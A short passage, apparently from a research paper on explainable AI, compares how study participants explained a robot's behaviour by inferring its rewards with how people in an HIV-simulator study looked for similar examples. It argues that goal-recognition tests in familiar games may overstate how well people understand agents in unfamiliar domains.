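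In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants explained a robot's behaviour in their own words, and two coders sorted the explanations. Most referred to features of the environment, the penalties they carried for the robot and how it traded them off, which means that people were inferring the robot's rewards. In the HIV simulator that Lage and colleagues used, by contrast, most people looked for similar examples. This may be because the simulator's blood measurements were disguised, which gave people little basis for working out what the agent was penalised for, whereas they can usually see why a robot might avoid something in its path. If so, tests of goal recognition in a familiar game like Ms. Pacman may overestimate how well people would do in a domain they don't know.
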